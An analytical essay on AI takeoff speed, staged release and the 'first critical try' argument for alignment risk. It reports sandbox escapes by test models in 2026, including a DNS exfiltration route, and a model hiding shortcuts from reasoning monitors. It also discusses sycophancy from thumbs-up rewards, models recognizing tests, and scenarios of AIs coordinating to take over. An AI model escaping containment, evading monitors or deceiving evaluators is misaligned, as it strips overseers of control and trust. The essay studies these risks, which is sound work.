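*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a search by the research group AI Impacts for sudden jumps in progress across 37 technological trends. The group found ten events that each added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Because it was looking for jumps, its results can't be used to estimate how common they are.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, including candle making, radar and spaceflight. By his judgment, 19 had gone through a sudden jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called the jump big in 12 of the 50 (24%). Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 38%. Sempere also guessed that only a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would bring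 the rate to 8%.

Shah thought 24% was reasonable for a jump at some point in a field's history but far too high for a jump at one particular point, when AI reaches about human level. Researchers had also been working on AI for 60 years, so they had probably made the easy discoveries. And the disputed jump was much larger than most of those on the list.

Some of the 12 cases are doubtful. Radar improved very quickly during the Second World War, but governments were spending heavily on it, and gradualists expect more money to bring faster progress. Sempere also counted the transistor, because of a type invented in 1959 that made modern chips possible. At first, those transistors were slower and less reliable than existing ones, and the cost of computing fell at about the same rate before and after their invention. Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and warned that his interest in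 jumps might lead him to see too many. He used judgment, not just the count, to reach his estimate of about 30% for AI.

One commenter considered the exercise nearly useless, because with enough hindsight almost any change looks smooth on some graph. European ships improved gradually, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs. This seems the most important criticism for safety, because people can learn from a weaker version only if they see it in time to respond.

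Whether aviation counts as a sudden advance depends on the measure. Sempere includes it among his 12 big jumps, while Christiano uses it as an example of a slow start. Both descriptions are fair, because the ability to fly improved suddenly but planes did not suddenly improve people's ability to travel.

### A forecast from 2021

In the 2021 discussions, Yudkowsky suggested that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, while the economy still looked ordinary. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that this would happen before world output was growing steadily at 7% a year. A proof found with AI settled the conjecture in November 2026, when growth was still far below 7%.

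The proof shows that AI's abilities can far outpace its economic effects. But it gives little reason to favor Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's or the reverse, because Christiano had said such a proof would not surprise him much, and Yudkowsky had put the chance of seeing one before AI ended the world at only 40% to 65%.

Christiano's more recent forecasts are harder to reconcile with his essay. He now gives about a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence arrives within a year. That would leave no time for the economy to double over four years beforehand. Yudkowsky had argued that output was the wrong thing to measure, because regulations and slow adoption would hold growth down whatever AI could do. If he is right, people watching the economy for an early warning might never get one.

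### LeCun's turbojets

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related argument about safety in May 2024, after a leading safety researcher left OpenAI and called for urgent work on controlling AI smarter than people. LeCun replied that nobody yet had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared the call to someone in 1925 demanding a way to control airliners that would carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet was invented, and that engineers later did so through decades of careful refinement, with no special recipe for safety.

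The history of jet engines supports him. Germany's Jumo 004, the first jet engine in mass production, usually lasted only 10 to 25 hours in 1944. Modern airliner engines can run for more than 20,000 hours before they need to come off the wing. Regulators relaxed their rules as reliability improved. US rules had generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case one engine failed. The FAA allowed some of them two hours in 1985 and three hours in 1988. For three hours, an airliner's engines had to shut down in flight no more than about once in 50,000 hours. If the engines fail independently, the chance that the second also fails during a three-hour diversion is then

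3 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 1 in 17,000

This was staged release done well, with each extension based on a measured record. It worked because an engine failure is obvious, the aircraft can usually land on the other engine, and mechanics can take the failed one apart. An AI that misleads its users, by contrast, may appear to be working normally.

LeCun's reason for waiting also no longer holds. Whether or not the comparison with cats is fair, by the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing models that could break into another company's computers. Anyone who accepts the turbojet analogy should now want the refinement to be well under way.

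### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives three reasons for releasing AI in stages: the company learns about safety and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people get the benefits sooner. OpenAI's *Safety at every step* also lists feedback from real use, after training and testing, as a way to make its AI safer.

Staged release began in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so at first it released only a version less than a tenth as large. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

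Outside researchers used the delay to study the smaller versions. In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size. This suggested that releasing the full model would add little danger. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by November. But GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much harm however OpenAI released it. The company also had limited control over the timing, since two graduate students had published their own copy of the full-size model in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

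OpenAI learned more from wider use of its next model, GPT-3. It had worried mainly about political disinformation, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. GPT-3 was already capable of producing both, but OpenAI had not predicted that people would want to use it that way.

### The update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on April 28.

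OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several checks before release. The update did well on automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. OpenAI also gave it to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery, and its managers trusted the test results and user data over the testers' impressions.

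The likely cause was that OpenAI had started rewarding the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened another one that had limited flattery.

A larger trial of the same kind would not have helped. The problem was common and the trial used real users, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery makes people like answers more. OpenAI learned of the problem because ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users who could compare their experiences in public.

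The episode went fairly well as a case of trial and error. Users noticed the fault within days, OpenAI could restore the old version in about a day, and its engineers found a plausible cause. OpenAI then said it would test for flattery and treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a release, even when other results looked good. But users noticed partly because the flattery was crude. If the update had been half as flattering, many might have preferred it, and any harm from bad advice would have been much harder to trace.

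Withdrawing a model also gets harder as people grow attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

### Failures before release

Staged release assumes that an AI is safely under control until its developer gives it to outsiders. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed for exceptions. OpenAI required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development as well for models with "Critical" capability, whether or not it planned to release them.

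In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had also gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during tests. No public user was involved in these incidents, so a cautious release could not have prevented them. The first critical try could also happen during testing, before anyone outside the company had used the system.

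OpenAI responded by taking smaller steps in training. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. It also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold so that it could first study behavior and check its safeguards in smaller runs. OpenAI acknowledged that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

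In September another model, which was supposed to be searching for information as part of its training, got out through a different gap and sent questions to a public chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model sent them through DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

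This second escape supports both sides. OpenAI had not closed every gap after the July incident, and it learned of this one only when a model used it. But the September incident did much less damage, and a second AI that monitors training caught it. OpenAI then cut frontier training off from the live internet altogether, instead of trying to block each route.

Ordinary pre-release tests also worked that month, leading OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was not always honest with users about what it had done. OpenAI already knew to look for these faults, unlike the flattery in GPT-4o.

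In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes the system it has built since then. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI's strongest models constantly look for ways out of the training environment so that engineers can close them. A central system called Control Room can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. The Insider reports that research jobs need Control Room's permission to run a model, and that if Control Room fails, all requests to frontier research models stop until it recovers.

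These reviews resemble the stages of a drug trial, but OpenAI has less to base them on. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company would like a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence, before any frontier training run of this kind continues. It also says that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability. This is a problem for a company that relies on gradualism, because the more a model's behavior changes from one level to the next, the less its developers can learn from the level below.

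### When the strongest models stay inside

Axios reported on November 24, 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. The companies had struggled to contain or control these models in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe.

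Public use could then teach much less about the most dangerous systems. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and a billion outside users, and each week a model seriously harms one user in 100,000. If the company releases the model publicly, about 10,000 people are harmed in the first week, and the company would be very likely to notice. If only employees use the model, the company should expect an average of one case every 20 weeks, and may well dismiss it as a fluke.

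Employees also use AI differently from the public. They mostly do technical work, and few will ask a model whether to stop taking their medicine. A company that tested GPT-4o's update only on its engineers might never have learned how the model responded to lonely or unwell people.

For other dangers, testing a model with a company's own staff works better than releasing it. The company can record everything the model does, give it long and difficult tasks, and stop it quickly. The model for long-running tasks that OpenAI paused in July revealed new kinds of failure under these conditions. A trial with a billion people is also a poor way to test an AI that might escape or deceive its operators. Companies still learn about misuse, bad advice and effects on society from public release, but they now have to learn about loss of control mostly from internal use.

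Internal use does little to help society adapt, which was one of OpenAI's original goals for staged release. Outsiders can't prepare for abilities they haven't seen, and the gap between public and internal models may grow. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and 20 other experts have called on governments to place auditors inside frontier AI companies, according to PYMNTS. Auditors could at least tell the public how capable the internal models are and how often they have failed.

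In his debate with Cotra, Narayanan's plan to build defenses after early warnings relies on using better AI to defend against better AI. If no warning came, he thinks the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough. Cotra worries that powerful AI systems might work together against human control, in which case people could not rely on some AIs to restrain others. OpenAI's use of one AI to monitor another's training worked in September, but it would fail if the two AIs worked together in this way.

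### A proposal for agreed limits

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but only after companies showed that their safeguards were good enough for the next level. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). In effect, they want companies to agree to keep progress gradual instead of assuming it will be.

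Such limits need a measure of ability. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and has usually improved smoothly as companies trained larger models, so companies could use it to define small steps between models.

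Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

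Perplexity is also a strange way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models predict the next token better than people, although these models were far worse than people at most work.

Sempere's readers ran into the same difficulty in 2020 when they argued about whether GPT-3 was a sudden jump. Shah pointed out that its perplexity had followed the existing trend. Another commenter replied that a model could stay on that trend and still suddenly get much better at reasoning or writing code. A limit on perplexity would not prevent such a jump, so companies would also need to measure the abilities that make a model dangerous, such as breaking into computers or deceiving the people who test it.

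## The fast-takeoff case: a first try that cannot be repeated

Agreed limits could keep each step in AI progress small enough to study. But Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that after one of those steps, a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. In 2022 he listed dozens of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and he attributed much of the danger to the need to succeed on this "first critical try". He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made the case to a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

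### The argument in steps

The argument is about alignment, the work of making an AI want what its developers intend. It has six premises:

1. Developers will at some point build an AI, or a group of AIs, that could overpower humanity if it tried.
2. If it did try, nobody could correct the mistake and start again.
3. Developers therefore have to do all their testing on AIs that could not succeed.
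4. An AI that could succeed differs from those in ways that no test fully reproduces. It is more capable, it has options that the earlier AIs lacked, and it may be able to tell that its opportunity is real.
5. Developers train AIs without understanding in detail what happens inside them, so they cannot calculate whether good behavior will survive the change.
6. Many things will change between the tests and the case that matters, and some of the methods that worked on weaker AIs will fail.

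Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that anyone who builds a superintelligence with methods like today's will lose control of it, and that everyone will die.

The conclusion also depends on what a badly aligned AI would want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Early humans who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, which left people with a taste for sugar. Once people controlled their food supply, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Training could likewise give an AI strange goals that produce helpful behavior only while it is weak. With enough power, it might pursue those goals at humanity's expense, much as people destroy orangutans' forests without wishing the animals harm.

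Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible. He wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, because the book would contain the simple ideas that turned out to work. Such ideas can take a long time to find. For years, most neural networks used a fairly complicated function called a sigmoid, until researchers found that networks learned much better with a simpler one, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They could find this out because a network that learned badly did no harm, and they could train another.

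The argument does not depend on a fast takeoff either, although Yudkowsky thinks one is likely. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the book's online supplement, he and Soares say that sudden jumps in AI's abilities are only their best guess. Slow progress would give researchers more time to study weak AIs, but the first AI able to overpower humanity would still be untested in that position. Fast progress would be worse because more safety methods could fail at once.

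Another part of the supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, illustrates the problem with a co-worker named Bob. Before making Bob the dictator of a country, people could make him the mock dictator of a town and see whether he abused his power. But the townspeople could still beat him up or refuse him the job, so his good behavior would reveal little about what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to convince an AI that it had a real chance to seize power, but they could test only AIs weak enough to fool. They could also study what happens inside a weak AI. But to apply those findings to a superintelligence, they would need a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it becomes more intelligent, and they could not check that theory in advance.

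### Space probes, reactors and Newton

Yudkowsky, Soares and others compare AI alignment to launching a space probe. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, points out in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a space agency that loses a Mars lander can try again after a few years and a few hundred million dollars. Despite this important difference, he found that the history of such projects made alignment look harder.

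The comparison with space missions is most convincing about the need for theory. The James Webb telescope's builders could rely on well-understood physics, while AI developers have no equally reliable theory of how their systems work. The famous failures in space support the comparison less, because a feasible ground test would have exposed most of them. They show that people skip tests, which is a different problem from having no adequate test.

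An AI can also be harder to test than a probe, because it may recognize that it is being tested. One commenter on the argument imagined a satellite that runs one program during tests and another in flight, so its engineers could never run the flight program on the ground.

The book also compares AI to nuclear reactors, as Yudkowsky had done before. He had likened a powerful AI to a reactor core, which is safe only while its design keeps the reaction in check, whereas a weak AI is safe because it cannot do much harm, whatever its goals. A rise of less than 1% in the multiplication factor can turn a reactor as slow as Fermi's first pile into one whose power surges too fast for anyone to react, as at Chernobyl. AI that speeds up AI research might escape control in a similar way, by accelerating its own growth faster than people can react.

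As Adler notes, nuclear engineers know exactly when a reaction will start to grow out of control, but nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before it becomes very dangerous. This makes AI the harder case. Fermi could approach the critical point safely only because he knew from theory which number to measure, which suggests that a similar theory would help with AI.

Even a very good theory can fail outside the conditions in which people have tested it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making a delivery to another star, but will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Physicists who had just discovered Newton's laws could point to thousands of successful predictions. But those laws give wrong answers near the speed of light, and one of the few warnings would have been that Mercury's orbit shifted by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than the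 laws predicted. A regulator would have had to refuse permission for the delivery because of that discrepancy.

The story shows that a lot of evidence can still mislead people about new conditions, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Newton's laws also worked in some new conditions, such as when engineers used them to send astronauts safely to the Moon.

### What people can learn before the first critical try

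In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try from the claim that they can learn nothing useful beforehand.

People constantly do things that have to go right the first time. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water would get no second try if it contained a fatal dose of poison, but bottled water is almost never poisoned. So a first critical try is worrying only if failure is reasonably likely, and people can often judge that without failing first. Astronauts landed on the Moon on the first attempt because engineers had learned enough from similar situations where less was at stake. AI developers can also learn from experiments, and from catching an AI that tries to seize power and fails. Carlsmith thinks much of the disagreement is about whether those safer situations are similar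 enough to the dangerous one. He considers it especially important that AIs may actively work against attempts to discover their motives.

*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* argues that the first critical try need not be the first attempt to develop a method. Engineers do not have to build the same bridge a hundred times to know it will stand, and physicists ruled out igniting the atmosphere before they tested a bomb. But both examples rely on calculations from well-understood physics, and the essay concedes that researchers are still far from being able to set comparable limits on what a general AI will do.

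Carlsmith also ties the idea of a critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans, and describes four kinds of this advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What the AIs could do | Prospects for preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over without help from other AIs | Possible if the rest of the world stays powerful enough, and worth working toward |
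| Coordination | Several AIs could take over by working together, and are able to do so | Harder, because people may need some of these AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs could disempower humanity by seeking power within a short period, even without working together | Harder still, because preventing the AIs from coordinating would not be enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same could happen over a longer period | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have more time to correct each case |

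Suppose one AI escapes from a company and copies itself onto servers in one country, and an unrelated AI does the same elsewhere. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have contained the first before the second begins, but they may not have if the gap is only a few days. A war or natural disaster could give many AIs a reason to act at about the same time, even if they had never communicated.

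Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky's first premise is partly a matter of choice, since people can try to ensure that no single AI ever has enough power to take over. But the obvious way to restrain a very capable AI is to use other capable AIs, which could gradually give AIs as a group the power that people had denied to each one. Carlsmith expects that some group of AIs will eventually be able to take over together if development continues unabated. He adds that people may not recognize the first critical try when it comes.

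### Whether safety methods will carry over

Yudkowsky has also argued about the gap with Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously. Shlegeris accepts that developers cannot safely test an AI in a position where it could really take over. But he thinks this alone is not a strong argument, because test conditions always differ from conditions in use. In an online discussion of *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, one participant notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

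Yudkowsky replied with a rough example in which 24 things change between the AIs that people can safely test and the first one that could kill them. Researchers notice early signs of 12 changes and, by thinking ahead, recreate 6 more in the laboratory. The other 6 surprise them. Two thirds of their safety methods still work after these surprises, but one third fail, and in Yudkowsky's example everyone dies.

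Whether everyone dies depends on how the methods fit together. Suppose there are six methods, and each independently has a two-thirds chance of surviving. If people are safe only when all six work, their chance is

(2/3)^6 ≈ 9%

If any one method is enough, their chance is

1 − (1/3)^6 ≈ 99.9%

Another participant in the exchange illustrated this objection with several monitors that look for dangerous plans. If people can shut the AI off as soon as one monitor raises an alarm, the AI has to get past all of them.

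The 99.9% is still far too optimistic, because it assumes that the methods fail independently. Two emergency pumps at a reactor offer little extra protection if they share a valve, and an AI that wanted to seize power would look for a weakness that the methods share. Shlegeris agrees that the danger is greatest when an AI is working against its developers, because the ability that lets it succeed may also let it hide the problem. He therefore wants developers to study weaker AIs to make sure that later ones are not working against their developers.

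### Problems that trials hide

Trial and error can also fail without any AI plotting against people. Wentworth compares reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI, to an executive who paid software developers for reducing the number of error messages. People rate an AI's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. This fixes some of the faults people notice but also favors faults they overlook. A company that trains until it sees no more problems may only have taught the AI to produce less noticeable ones.

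Google accidentally ran an experiment of this kind in 2026. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated how much the model had improved.

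Yudkowsky had predicted this effect in 2022, writing that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts would produce some better thoughts and some bad ones that were harder to detect. Google's figures are good evidence for that, but they do not show that the model meant to deceive anyone, since the penalty could have just taught it not to mention shortcuts. Google must have had another way to detect shortcuts, or it could not have counted the unmentioned ones. The company now uses the case to explain why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. People saw this failure and learned from it, but they may not have a second way to check a more capable AI.

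Monitoring a model's written reasoning still gives some protection. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the finished model can often defeat this monitoring when it has a reason to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Taking over the world would presumably be a hard task, although a future model might plan a takeover without writing anything down.

People may also not know what to look for, and a trial covers only the questions that someone thinks to ask, as the early tests of leaded gasoline showed. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord at war with an enemy who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord sees the enemy run water through a pile of dung and mix the result with coal and brimstone, and has no reason to fear this more than any other strange ceremony. One AI could warn him that the powder will explode, while another could claim that the ceremony lets people see distant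 places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them. He could make some powder and test it, but he would be mixing explosives in his own yard, using a recipe from an AI he had no reason to trust. Asking an expert would not solve the problem, because people who know little about a subject have trouble telling good experts from bad ones.

Some goals are also hard to measure. Wentworth borrows an example from Paul Christiano about a voter who is considering a candidate. An AI can learn to win the voter's support by trying many arguments and seeing which ones work, but it cannot learn to help the voter decide well in the same way, because a misled voter may feel just as well informed. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them. If developers reward an AI for reducing the number of reports, more trials will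 make it better at doing so but will not show whether people are safer.

### When an AI recognizes the test

Recent AI models, including Gemini 4 Argon, notice much more often than earlier models when they are being tested. Mowshowitz is unsure how much this affects Argon's results, since there is evidence in both directions. In reasoning that he quotes, Argon decides against hijacking a compiler, a program that translates code, because doing so would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. Argon made the right choice, but its reason would not apply to a hack that nobody could discover.

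A short calculation shows how much test recognition could matter. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is treacherous, meaning that it would misbehave whenever it thought nobody was testing it. If such a model recognizes half of all tests, the chance that it passes 20 in a row is about one in a million, so a clean record would be very reassuring. If it recognizes 99% of tests, the chance is

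0.99^20 ≈ 82%

A trustworthy model would always pass. After 20 clean tests, the probability that the model is treacherous is therefore

0.82 ÷ (1 + 0.82) ≈ 45%

The researcher has run 20 tests and learned almost nothing. Good results are less reassuring when the model can recognize a test, but recognizing one is not itself evidence that the model is dangerous. A good driver also knows when an examiner is in the car, and drives just as carefully after the examiner leaves.

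### Many failures or one

Critics object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer a false choice between alignment that works and alignment that fails. Gradualists argue that people can correct an AI's faults along the way and that the result doesn't have to be perfect.

An alignment researcher defends a version of this view in the discussion of *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*. The researcher argues that there will be many generations of Bob, and that people will gradually trust them with longer and more important work. People could learn from many failures that are worse than leaking someone's private data but don't kill everyone. For all the Bobs to seem helpful until the end, they would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks, and an early model would have to care enough about a later model's success to wait for it. The researcher accepts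 that people might explain away the warnings, but thinks humanity would then have had many chances and missed them all.

Others in the discussion reply that the intermediate failures do not test the case that matters, in which an AI is able to take over. An AI with no chance of winning has a good reason to behave, whatever it wants. People can improve their monitoring after each failure they catch, but they will find out whether it is good enough only when an AI does have a chance. Learning to stop a model from giving out drug recipes may also teach them little about stopping it from seizing power.

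The participants also disagree about what would be reassuring. One wants companies to reduce failures on their current safety tests almost to zero before they build anything stronger. Another warns that a company focused on reducing the number of failures will mistake a lower number for progress. Wentworth has a similar worry about training until no problems are visible.

In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that alignment could in principle tolerate some errors, if the developers knew what they were doing. They deny that a mostly aligned AI would produce a mostly good future. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time today may do so for reasons that no longer apply once it has more power.

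The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 support the gradualist side, since they were serious, visible failures by AIs that could not overpower humanity. They are weaker evidence that such warnings will continue, because people know only about the failures they detected, and a more capable AI would be better at avoiding detection.

### Iterating toward an AI that accepts correction

Developers might not need to get an AI's goals exactly right if it reliably let people correct it or switch it off, and helped them find its faults. Researchers call such an AI "corrigible". In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) asks whether people could start with a roughly corrigible AI and improve it step by step.

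Harms imagines an AI called Yunna, which can run as thousands of copies, each about as capable as a very intelligent person. People can read its reasoning, specialists study its internal workings, and traps test whether it will misbehave. Training rewards it for shutting down when asked and for reporting other copies that encourage it to scheme. The trainers make some mistakes, so Yunna learns a slightly wrong idea of corrigibility and might behave badly in situations unlike its training.

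Harms then gives rough probabilities that each of three dangers would ruin the plan: 25% for a sudden jump in ability, 50% for deception or hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what corrigibility really is. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the three dangers are independent. If the same precautions protected against all three, the chance of success could be as high as 30% on these figures. If avoiding one danger made another more likely, the chance could be close to zero. Harms considers the whole project reckless and expects it to fail, but does not think anyone can know in advance that it must.

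Wentworth is much more certain that it would fail. He replies that training rewards Yunna for what it writes and does, not for the thinking behind it. Pretending to search its mind for bad intentions might be easier than really doing so, and could earn a better score. Harms compares this to teaching algebra. A student who passes one test may have cheated or memorized a few tricks, but one who also solves harder problems with the teacher out of the room has probably learned the subject. Behavior can reveal motives too. When researchers play the sound of running water through a speaker, beavers build dams over it, which suggests that they want to stop the noise. Harms acknowledges that a beaver doesn't know anyone is studying it.

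Wentworth's deeper objection is that people who use one thing as a proxy for another are usually wrong about how the two are related. Medicine offers some support for both Wentworth and the view he objects to. Bone density was a misleading proxy in the fluoride trial, but researchers learned this because they could also count fractures. No measurement of an AI's motives is yet as reliable as a fracture count, and the event that would show such a measurement was misleading is the one people are trying to prevent.

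People's own decisions also affect how much they can learn by iteration. By 2026 some safety researchers were arguing that every alignment plan involves a step into untested conditions, so the priority should be to make those steps smaller. Developers could change less between models and look for ways to test superhuman abilities under conditions where people would survive a failure. This would require companies and governments to compete less intensely.

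### How much time there may be

The speed of takeoff determines how many such steps people could take. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happen that soon, the most important part of the takeoff could last less than a year. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. That speedup might not continue, since AI research also needs computing power and experiments that take time to run.

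The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

If each round of release and repair takes six months, the AI Futures Project's faster scenario leaves time for about two rounds, while Erdil's median date leaves time for about 26. The extra rounds would help a great deal if Harms is right that iteration might work. On Yudkowsky's view they would help less, because they would all take place before the AI could overpower anyone, though they would give researchers time to develop a better theory. Even by Erdil's estimate, there is about a one-in-five chance that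 researchers will not have most of that time.
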